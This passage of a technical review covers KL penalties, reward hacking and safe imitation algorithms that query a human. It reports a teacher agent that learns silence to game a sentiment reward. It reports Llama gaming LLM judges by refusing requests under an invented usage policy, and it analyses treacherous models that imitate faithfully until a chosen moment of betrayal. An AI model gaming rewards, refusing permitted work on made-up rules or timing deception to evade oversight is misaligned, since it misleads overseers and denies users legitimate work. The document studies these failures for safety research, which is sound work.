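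If a reward-seeking policy can delay getting the reward, it can exploit such events by imitating faithfully until one occurs. The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences of its parts, so faithful imitation adds no divergence and leaves the full allowance for later. Until the event, observers would see normal behaviour.

### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

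Proposition 1 shows that a policy close in KL divergence to a well-trained imitator need not be close to the demonstrator, even when the imitator is. KL divergence differs in this way from distance on a map, where two places near a third must be fairly near each other.

Suppose a driver never crosses a double white line. An imitator trained on a lot of this driver's behavior still can't rule out a crossing, so it assigns one a probability of 0.001. A policy trained for speed crosses with a probability of 0.01. The divergence from the imitator is tiny for both the demonstrator (0.001 nats) and the trained policy (0.014 nats). The divergence of the trained policy from the demonstrator is infinite, because the driver never crosses. A penalty calculated from the driver's true probabilities would have prevented every crossing, but developers have only the imitator's estimates.

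### The imitator acting alone

Theorem 1 is much less alarming without an optimiser. An imitator that draws its actions from the average does not search for the altered programs, and with Δ = 20 the theorem guarantees them a share of only about one in a million when the new event occurs. This is a lower limit, so their true share could be larger. Other altered programs, such as one that predicts the demonstrator will repeat a single word forever, also have shares.

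If the true demonstrator is on the list with prior weight w, the imitator assigns every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the demonstrator assigns it. The divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator, summed over a run of any length in which the demonstrator acts, is therefore at most log(1/w), so the imitator can make large errors only rarely. For a demonstrator whose program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is 1,000 bits in total, which averages a thousandth of a bit per action over a million actions.

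However, those errors may all happen at the bridge. If the grass rule and the asphalt rule have equal weights, a Bayesian imitator follows the grass rule there half the time, even without a reward or an optimiser. Averaging reduces the chance of failure from certainty to one half, which is still hardly safe. Training on a reward adds a different problem, because it can raise the probability of whichever option scores best, including options that the imitator alone would almost never choose.

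### A teacher that learned to keep quiet

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023, played the student and served as the teacher's base policy. They used the version trained only to predict text. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

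Developers usually apply a fixed penalty to each token's divergence, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't find a setting that worked. A small penalty stopped affecting the agent's behavior once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a larger one kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a network with a hard limit on the divergence over the whole conversation, set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

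The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the sentiment model rates an empty reply as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the teacher could establish this pattern in the first few turns and then continue it using few more nats. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of them on the same change and succeeded only partly.

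GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the less optimised teacher higher. It rated the untrained base model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs.

A limit of 10 nats rules out any fixed behaviour that the base model would show less than once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from the people who wrote the training text, though they didn't measure this directly. When they doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total limit the same, silence was about as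 frequent as in the shorter conversation at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the limit per token had halved. This would happen if switching to silence used up part of the limit only once.

The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-maximising policies in general have short descriptions. An ordinary chat is also not an unprecedented event. The experiment had only seven runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward. They accept that the models were too weak to show the theorised failure exactly. Models in 2026 are far stronger, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often such failures occur now.

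### Later evidence on the penalty

Newer experiments give mixed results on how much a KL penalty helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with the penalty than without it. After further training made the reward model's scores deliberately conservative, the policy did better without the penalty, which had been excluding good policies far from the base model.

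In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on scores from other language models. They left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the scores rose during training while a stronger judge's scores for the same answers fell. With judges that did reason, Llama learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its own refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark, a third model acting as judge preferred Llama's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Like the teacher's silence, this kind of refusal works for many different prompts. The result supports the theory only indirectly, because the training did not use the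 penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results than the KL penalty from steering training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found that a redesigned reward reduced hacking with the penalty set to zero, although that reward still uses the base model. These later results weaken the claim by Cohen and colleagues that all leading language models are reward-seekers held to a base policy by KL divergence.

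These experiments also don't show whether a failure comes from a fault in the reward or from the imitator's uncertainty in an unfamiliar situation. A faulty reward could be enough, because a KL penalty can fail even with a perfect base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured didn't appear to have heavy-tailed errors.

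### Networks that are sure of themselves in the wrong places

Theorem 1 assumes that an imitator becomes less certain when something new happens. Language models may not do this. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry et al., 2025) compared small models with Bayesian predictions on prompts unlike the training data. The models were less likely than a Bayesian learner to settle on a single explanation, and they could combine familiar parts in new ways even where the Bayesian posterior was undefined. The theorem's exact shares may therefore not apply to language models.

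*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports a robot-control failure in the opposite direction. The imitators output an average action and a spread around it. For a simulated robot hand opening a door, the spread was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them, where confidence was least justified. The KL penalty contains the squared difference between the trained policy's average action and the imitator's, divided by twice the square of the imitator's spread. A difference of 1 adds 50 nats to the penalty at a spread of 0.1 and 5,000 at a spread of 0.01. The penalty therefore kept the trained policy close to a poor guess and made learning slow and unstable.

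Rudner and colleagues fixed this by using a Gaussian process as the imitator, because its spread widens away from the data. The penalty then relaxed in unfamiliar states, and the robots learned much better. But the same relaxation gives a reward-seeker its freedom in Theorem 1. In a new situation, an averaged imitator may restrict a policy to the wrong action if it is confident, and it barely constrains the policy if it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues propose to avoid this by applying the minimum rule to the plausible models, so that disagreement between them tightens the limit instead of loosening it.

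## Theory: acting only when the plausible models agree

A Bayesian imitator that gives equal weight to the grass rule and the asphalt rule follows the wrong one at the bridge half the time. It could do better by noticing that the rules disagree there and asking the driver. Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to do this. The demonstrator is available throughout, and the imitator acts alone only to the extent that its plausible models agree. The environment never restarts, so a crash at any point is final.

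### How the imitator picks an action

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, just as an averaging imitator does. At every step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, so that ν₁ has the most weight, ν₂ the next most, and so on.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. Developers choose α, which is a small number.
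3. It applies the minimum rule to the kept models, so each action gets the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and what is left over is the probability of a query.

In symbols, with K for the set of kept models, h for the history and θ for the probability of a query,

$$\nu_n \in K \ \text{ if } \ w(\nu_n \mid h) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\nu_m \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\nu \in K} \nu(a \mid h)$$

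Suppose four models have weights of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.03. The running totals are 0.70, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. The imitator keeps the top three models and drops the last, because its weight of 0.01 is less than α times its running total, which is 0.03. A dropped model can return if the demonstrator's later actions favour it.

The grass rule and the asphalt rule give different steering directions at the bridge. The minimum probability of each direction across the two rules is therefore 0, so the imitator queries the driver with probability 1. If the driver's answer contradicts the grass rule, that rule's weight falls to 0, and the imitator doesn't need to query at the next bridge.

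The imitator updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, so a reward-seeking policy can't gain weight by acting, as it can with an averaging imitator. Taking the minimum across models also limits the effect of a bad model. A program altered to predict reward-seeking after some new event may have enough weight to stay in the set. It can then cause unnecessary queries, but it can't raise the probability of any action above what the true model assigns, provided the true model is also in the set.

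### Keeping the true model in the set

That proviso has two parts. The true demonstrator must be on the original list (realizability), and its weight must never fall so low that the imitator drops it. Cohen and colleagues assume the former. Their Theorem 2 covers the latter:

$$P(\text{the true model is in } K \text{ at every step}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w^*}$$

where w* is the prior weight of the true model. If w* is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 99.9%.

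This is because bad luck can lower the true model's weight, but large falls are rare. In the earlier example of a driver at a junction, the two models gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that the driver would slow down. If the first model is true, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the driver slows down and falls to 0.125 when the driver doesn't. The inverse of the weight starts at 2 and becomes either 1.33 or 8, so its average is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as its starting value. In general, the average of this inverse never rises above 1/w*. A positive quantity with this property has at most an α/w* chance of ever reaching 1/α. The imitator keeps the model as long as its weight stays above α.

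Developers can strengthen this guarantee as much as they like by lowering α, but a lower α keeps more wrong models in the set and so causes more queries. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w*, but they offer no general method for estimating w*, and nobody knows its value for a real person. If developers overestimate w* and set α too high, the imitator may drop the true model, and the remaining guarantees no longer apply.

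Realizability is harder to ensure. Cohen and colleagues admit that a computer model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real one, and that the assumption is infeasible in many settings. If every model on the list follows the grass, they all agree at the bridge, and the imitator swerves without a query. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a close approximation to the demonstrator would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

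### How often the imitator needs help

An imitator that always queried would be perfectly safe and of no use. Theorem 1 limits the queries:

$$\text{average of } \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^{\,3} \ \le\ s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w^*} + 12\right)$$

Here θ_t is the probability of a query at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so it can be finite only if queries become rare.

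The theorem doesn't cap the total number of queries. If the query probability θ_t were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. The share of steps with a query would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. A finite sum of cubes means that the expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

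The constant s can be very large. Dividing α by ten multiplies s by a thousand. Because α must be smaller than w*, s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w*. A demonstrator whose shortest program is one bit longer has half the prior weight, and if the developers halve α to match, s becomes about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

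One proposal is to start with a long run of queries and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the models confidently predict a wrong action at some step, the demonstrator's answer nearly doubles the true model's weight. The initial queries help much less if the wrong models nearly always agree with the demonstrator and each errs at a different time.

### What happens to unlikely events

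People usually want an imitator so that events turn out roughly as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. Cohen and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with disasters, object to the upper limit that most earlier theory puts on how bad a single step can be. They argue that people keep devastating events very rare, so raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than raising another's from 1% to 2%.

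As long as the true model is in the set, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Suppose every kept model gives a dangerous action a probability of 0.01, but the models disagree enough about other actions that the imitator queries half the time. The imitator takes the dangerous action with probability 0.01, and the demonstrator takes it in 1% of the queries, which adds 0.005. The total is 0.015, or 1.5 times the demonstrator's rate. This factor can't exceed 2 at a single step, and an action the demonstrator never takes still has probability 0. The factors multiply over many steps, so limiting queries also improves safety.

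Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on any event B in the first t steps. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator acts the whole time. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that B happens and the true model stays in the set throughout is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} \;-\; 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

For very small p, the bound is roughly t²s divided by the cube of log(1/p). It approaches 0 as p does, but extremely slowly (polylogarithmically). Doubling the number of zeros after the decimal point in p only cuts the bound to about an eighth.

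The formula is of little practical use even in a very easy case. With two actions, a w* of 0.1 and an α of 0.01, s is about 500 million. The bound then falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^−346 over a single step, or about 10^−7,400 over 100 steps. Yet the simple argument above shows that a single step can at most double the probability. The algorithm is therefore much safer than Theorem 5 can show, at least over short runs. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the algorithm, Cohen said he hadn't proved that the imitator keeps a catastrophe's probability close to the demonstrator's. He was 75% confident that the problem was his proof technique, not the algorithm.

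The theorem also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A client who treats an email differently after learning that a machine wrote it would break this condition.

### A travel agent and three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. She chooses partly at random because her clients like variety. For each client and each feature, her probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of her consists of 12 of these probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models.

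The simulation runs for 32,768 steps. At each step, client 1 needs a recommendation with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 each with probability 1/16; otherwise no one does. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other pattern of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant that doesn't have one.

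With α set at 10^−14, the imitator queried the travel agent 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. Clients make about 12,300 requests in a run, so the travel agent handled only about 4% of them.

For one run, Cohen and colleagues report the posterior weights for client 2 at step 1,000, when that client would have made about 60 requests. One model had nearly all the weight. It gave probabilities of 2/3 for vegetarian options, 1 for a star, 1/3 for unfamiliar specialities and 1 for a good Instagram setting. Cohen and colleagues work out the minimum probability for a restaurant with a star and a good Instagram setting but no vegetarian options or unfamiliar specialities. The same weights determine the minimums for the other restaurants that the leading model allows.

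| Restaurant for client 2, with a star and a good setting | Leading model | Minimum over kept models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vegetarian options nor unfamiliar specialities | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Unfamiliar specialities only | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Vegetarian options only | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Both | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| Left over for a query | | 0.63 |

The kept models give the restaurant in the top row five different probabilities, from 0.111 to 0.444. The lowest comes from a model that puts unfamiliar specialities at 2/3 instead of 1/3. Its posterior weight was about one in four million, far above the cutoff of 10^−14, so it halved the probability that the imitator would pick this restaurant on its own. A model that was also wrong about the star would have lowered that probability to 0.074, but its weight, about 4 × 10^−15, was just below the cutoff.

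The number of queries is about what we would expect from this threshold. When the true probability is 2/3 and a wrong model has 1/3, each answer from the travel agent either halves or doubles the wrong model's relative weight. Two answers out of three halve it, so three answers produce one net halving on average. Reducing the relative weight to 10^−14 takes about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for three clients. An α ten times smaller would require only about ten more answers per client.

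If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubes here to about 2 × 10^50, even though a sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The example suggests that the algorithm can need far fewer queries than the theorem allows. However, the example strongly favours the algorithm, because the true travel agent is on the list by construction and none of the wrong models is designed to mislead.

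### Wrong models that take turns

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the harder case in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment concerns learned models that pursue their own goals. Such a model might predict the demonstrator accurately for a long time, then make a false prediction when that serves its goal. Commenters call these models treacherous or malign.

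Christiano imagines a learner that has N models, one right and the rest bad, and faces N decisions. On one decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the right model disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a different bad model recommends something else while all the rest recommend the right action. The learner therefore sees one model disagreeing with all the others every time, and it can't tell when that model is the right one. Since overruling the right model would be catastrophic, the learner has to query on every decision, so N models can force about N queries.

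If all the models start with equal weight, N is 1/w*, so the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w*. The total error of a Bayesian average grows only with the logarithm of 1/w*. Christiano guessed that the true model of a person has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), which would make any number of queries proportional to 1/w* impractical.

Cohen accepted the example and said that his own bound is worse still. He doubted that real models would behave this way from the start, because most wrong models would fail on almost any text that the person wrote. In this early phase, each query would remove a large share of the weight on wrong models, and the number of queries would grow only logarithmically. Christiano replied that this phase must end if there are any treacherous models, since a competent one would hardly ever make a wrong prediction before the moment it had chosen for its betrayal.

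Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher, proposed a way to reduce the cost. Her sketch assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and models that each predict one of them with certainty. It uses two numbers that the developers must know:

- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true model. The learner discards every model with less weight than this at the start.
- ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the malign models.

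At each step, let p₀ be the combined prior weight of the models that predict action 0 and have never been wrong, and let p₁ be the same for action 1. The learner outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts 1. It outputs 1 under the corresponding conditions, and otherwise it queries. Suppose ε is 0.001, p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.3. The learner outputs 0 without querying, because 0 would still have the majority if all the malign models were removed. The minimum rule would query here if any of the dissenting models were in the kept set.

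While the remaining weight is well above ε, a query happens only when the two sides are almost equal, so the answer eliminates about half the weight. Getting down to ε takes about log(1/ε) queries. After that, every query eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least δ, and there is room for only about ε/δ of them. The total is of the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

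With an ε of 0.001 and a δ of 0.00001, this is about 10 halvings plus 100 further queries, compared with 100,000 queries if the number needed were 1/δ.

Kosoy's sketch also assumes that a learner without malign models would be safe and that replacing a safe action with a query can't make things worse. She wanted a formal argument for the first assumption and said people should question the second. Christiano agreed that her reply settles how many queries are needed when the learner is Bayesian and the person it imitates acts predictably. If the person acts partly at random, he expected the number to be nearer ε²/δ², because a malign model could shift probabilities a little at a time.

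### Why Christiano still worried

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. A realistic model of a person might need a trillion bits, and he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which is enough to produce that ratio. Since 2^100 is about 10^30, answering that many queries at one per second would take about 4 × 10^22 years.

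Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter than a treacherous one, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the person would do and when to mislead. Christiano answered that a part of a program can take more bits to describe than the program that generates it. A short program could describe a simple world in which some intelligent process arises, works out how the person behaves, and predicts the person's actions until it has a reason to stop, while the intended model might have to describe the person directly. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure either length.

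Kosoy first argued that an enormous ε/δ would mean we probably live in a simulation ourselves, but later withdrew the argument. She then suggested changing the prior so that it no longer favours malign models of this kind. Christiano feared that a malign model could exploit any gap left in such a prior.

He also raised a concern about computation. Training a neural network resembles a search for one very probable model, and efficient systems will probably run only one model most of the time. Checking that model against every plausible alternative could multiply the computation required by ε/δ. Another commenter argued that most of the danger comes from the ways ordinary neural network training differs from Bayesian updating, and that the theorems don't address those differences.

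Christiano still worried that many systems might stop and wait at the same time. The theorems cover one learner with one demonstrator who always answers. If thousands of cars use similar models, a freak snowstorm could make the models in many of them disagree at once, overloading the people who answer queries just when the cars need them most. Waiting isn't always safe, so many cars stopping together would itself be a correlated error. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that works out how to organise such a world, instead of deploying huge numbers of robots that depend on human help.

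### An advisor who never makes a fatal mistake

Two years before this exchange, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analysed a learner that can ask for help while pursuing a reward. Reinforcement learning usually relies on trial and error, which fails if some errors are permanent. Kosoy gives the example of a machine with two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time it is pressed, and the other leads to a "trap", a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the learner doesn't know which button is which, no method can guarantee a good result, because pressing either one even once could put it in the trap.

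Kosoy adds an advisor who can take over at any step, and assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. Kosoy also assumes that in every situation the advisor has some minimum probability, such as 5%, of taking the best long-term action.

The learner has a finite list of weighted hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses, and if any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action, it delegates the step to the advisor.

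This check loosely resembles the minimum rule, but Cohen and colleagues use the minimum as the probability of acting, whereas Kosoy only requires it to be above 0. Kosoy's learner can therefore take the best action every time, even if the advisor takes it one time in twenty, so it can do much better than the advisor. But if the advisor took a fatal action even once in a billion steps, the check would no longer exclude it, and the learner might take it routinely. Kosoy's analysis assumes this doesn't happen. The minimum rule would keep the probability of such an action close to one in a billion at each step, but its imitator can't do better than the demonstrator.

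Under these assumptions, Kosoy gets better rates than Cohen and colleagues. The limit on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold when the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, and the average loss compared with the best policy approaches 0 as the learner plans further ahead. But the limit grows at least a thousandfold when the list contains a hundred times as many hypotheses. The proof also covers only environments with a finite number of states, while a car's camera never records exactly the same image twice.

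### Similar situations instead of a list of hypotheses

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian updating because it is usually too hard to compute in complex environments. Their learner instead checks whether the current situation resembles one in which a mentor has already helped it.

The key assumption is local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action. Then for any two situations x and x′,

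$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \ \le\ L\,\|x - x'\|$$

where the right side is the distance between the situations times a constant L. In words, if the mentor said that an action was right in one situation, then taking it in a very similar situation costs little safety.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without a further restriction on the mentor, a learner that asks for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the learner can't use help in one section to work out the right action in another.

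Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, so the learner can only guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.000025, because local generalization keeps the risk small in small sections. But the learner's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

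The further restriction is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The class must not be able to produce arbitrary patterns of actions across many situations, as the mentor in the example does. (The exact condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that aren't too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit.)

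The learner uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives weights to the policies in the class and proposes an action, such as "steer left". The learner then looks at past situations where it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor steered left. If the most similar one is close enough to the current situation, the learner steers left. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to keep the weights accurate. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the learner's total extra risk of a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach 0 as the planned number of steps grows.

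Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophes to earning reward. They split the learner's loss into two parts, one from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and one from ending up in worse situations. A learner that can avoid any catastrophe covered by the earlier result also keeps the second part small, because its choices hardly change which situations it ends up in.

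The three approaches require different things of the helper and of the learner's prior knowledge:

| | The helper | What the learner needs | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | May act at random and make mistakes, which the imitator may copy | A list that includes the true demonstrator, and a good choice of α | When kept models give different probabilities |
| Kosoy | Never takes a fatal action and sometimes takes the best one | A finite list that includes the true environment and advisor | When any remaining hypothesis says the advisor would never take the action |
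| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a fixed rule, which may be imperfect | A class that includes the mentor's rule, and a reliable measure of distance | When no similar situation supports the proposed action |

Only Plaut and colleagues assume anything about similarity between situations. Cohen and colleagues let the demonstrator behave completely differently in two almost identical situations, as long as some model on the list does the same. Allowing this requires a very long list of models.

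Relying on similarity also has a drawback, because situations with many features are rarely close to one another. In the 2025 result, the number of queries in T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would need about 32,000 queries with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. With the 960 pixels of Pomerleau's camera images as dimensions, the figure is about 993,000, so the algorithm would query the driver at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that a set of recordings made in advance could reduce the queries considerably.

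The learner also needs to measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. In their example of spots on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot is normally about as dangerous as a 3 mm one, but if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the learner must measure the two as far apart.

With a good measure of distance, the learner would ask the driver at the bridge even if every policy in its class followed the grass, because the image would be unlike any the driver had already handled. The minimum rule would miss this case. With a poor measure, such as the difference in brightness between pixels, a bridge at noon might count as closer to a familiar road than that same road at dusk. The learner would then ask for help on the familiar road every evening and drive onto the bridge without asking.

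## Theory: combining separately built advisors, some of them unsafe

The minimum rule protects an imitator only if the true demonstrator is among its models. Separately built advisors don't come with that guarantee, since all of them may be mediocre and some may be unsafe. Theorists who study this case therefore compare the combined system with the best advisor in the group, or with the safest few, instead of with a demonstrator.

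### Learning which advisors to trust

Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* starts with a forecaster who has to predict every day whether it will rain. Each morning, N advisors each say yes or no. The forecaster then picks an answer and learns by evening whether it rained. A method can guarantee that the forecaster won't do much worse than the best advisor, but it can't guarantee a low number of mistakes, because the advisors may be ignorant or may copy each other.

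Limiting the forecaster's mistakes is easy if one advisor is never wrong. The forecaster can ignore every advisor that has made a mistake and follow the majority of the rest. Each mistake by the forecaster then removes at least half of the remaining advisors, so with 16 advisors it can make at most four mistakes. But as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, this rule stops working once every advisor has made a mistake, which usually happens quite soon.

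The weighted-majority algorithm lowers an advisor's influence instead of ending it:

1. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1.
2. Each day, the forecaster adds up the weights behind "yes" and the weights behind "no", and picks the answer with more.
3. Once the correct answer is known, the forecaster halves the weight of every advisor who was wrong.

Let M be the number of mistakes the forecaster has made and m the number the best advisor has made. The total weight starts at N. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is therefore at most N(3/4)^M. The best advisor alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. So

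$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \le N\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad M \ \le\ \frac{m+\log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \ \approx\ 2.41\,(m+\log_2 N)$$

With 16 advisors, the best of whom has made 5 mistakes, the limit is 2.41 × 9, or about 22, whether the forecasts run for a month or a century. Adding 1,000 useless advisors would raise it only to about 36.

The forecaster can do better by picking one advisor at random each day, with probability proportional to its weight, and copying that advisor's answer. Blum shows that this cuts the expected number of mistakes in the example to less than 13. If the forecaster uses milder penalties and adjusts them over time, the ratio of its mistakes to the best advisor's approaches 1 as the mistakes add up.

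### What a limit on mistakes leaves out

The forecaster updates the weights only in step 3, so it has to receive the correct answer after each choice. Without that feedback, the worst advisor keeps as much influence as the best.

The limit also counts all mistakes equally, however harmful they are. On the first day all the weights are equal, so nine bad advisors out of 16 decide what happens. An advisor that is right for a year and then recommends something disastrous still has its full weight when it does so. Plaut and colleagues point out that most guarantees of this kind assume the learner can recover from every mistake.

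They instead measure success by the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose each mistake carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Someone who copied the best advisor and made 5 mistakes would have a 59% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A forecaster who made 22 mistakes would have about a 10% chance, even though the algorithm had worked as guaranteed.

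### Several imperfect oracles

In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) study advisors for tasks such as driving, where, unlike in weather forecasting, each choice affects what happens next. They call the advisors oracles, though all of them may be mediocre. The learner can hand over to an oracle mid-run and see how much reward it collects, but doesn't know in advance what each oracle is good at.

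Some obvious ways of combining oracles fail. A fixed weighted mixture can be quite bad even if only one oracle is bad. Multiplying the oracles' probabilities for each action fails when two oracles put all their probability on different actions, since every product is then zero. Picking the oracle with the best overall record makes no use of what the others do well.

Cheng and colleagues propose a benchmark that depends on the situation. Let V^k(s) be the total reward that oracle k would collect from situation s to the end of the task. The benchmark is the highest of these values:

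$$f^{\max}(s) = \max_k V^k(s)$$

Suppose a journey has a motorway part and a town part. Driver A earns 10 on the motorway and 2 in town, and driver B earns 2 on the motorway and 10 in town. Each would earn 12 alone, so the benchmark at the start is 12. A learner that looks one step ahead adds the reward for the next part to the benchmark for what remains. Driving the motorway like A scores 10 + 10 = 20, and driving it like B scores 2 + 10 = 12, so the learner copies A on the motorway and B in town, and earns 20.

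Cheng and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead never does worse than the benchmark. At each step, the best action's reward plus the benchmark at the next state is at least the current benchmark, because the learner could have copied the best oracle for that step. When we add up these inequalities over a whole run, the intermediate benchmarks cancel, so the total reward is at least the benchmark at the start.

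In practice the values V^k are unknown, so the MAMBA algorithm estimates them. In each round, the learner runs its own policy up to a random moment and then lets a randomly chosen oracle finish. The rewards improve the estimate of that oracle's value. The learner then completes a run by itself and adjusts its policy using all the estimates. According to the paper's Theorem 1, the best policy MAMBA finds matches the benchmark on average, apart from losses due to the limits of the policy class and errors in learning. More rounds reduce the random errors but not the systematic error in the estimated values.

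MAMBA is a poor defence against an unsafe advisor. It needs a reward that reflects what people want and many trial runs in which failure is acceptable. If one of eight oracles is dangerous, it finishes about one in eight of the shared runs. Because the benchmark is the maximum of the oracles' estimated values, it also takes on the inflated value if the learner overrates one oracle in an unfamiliar situation.

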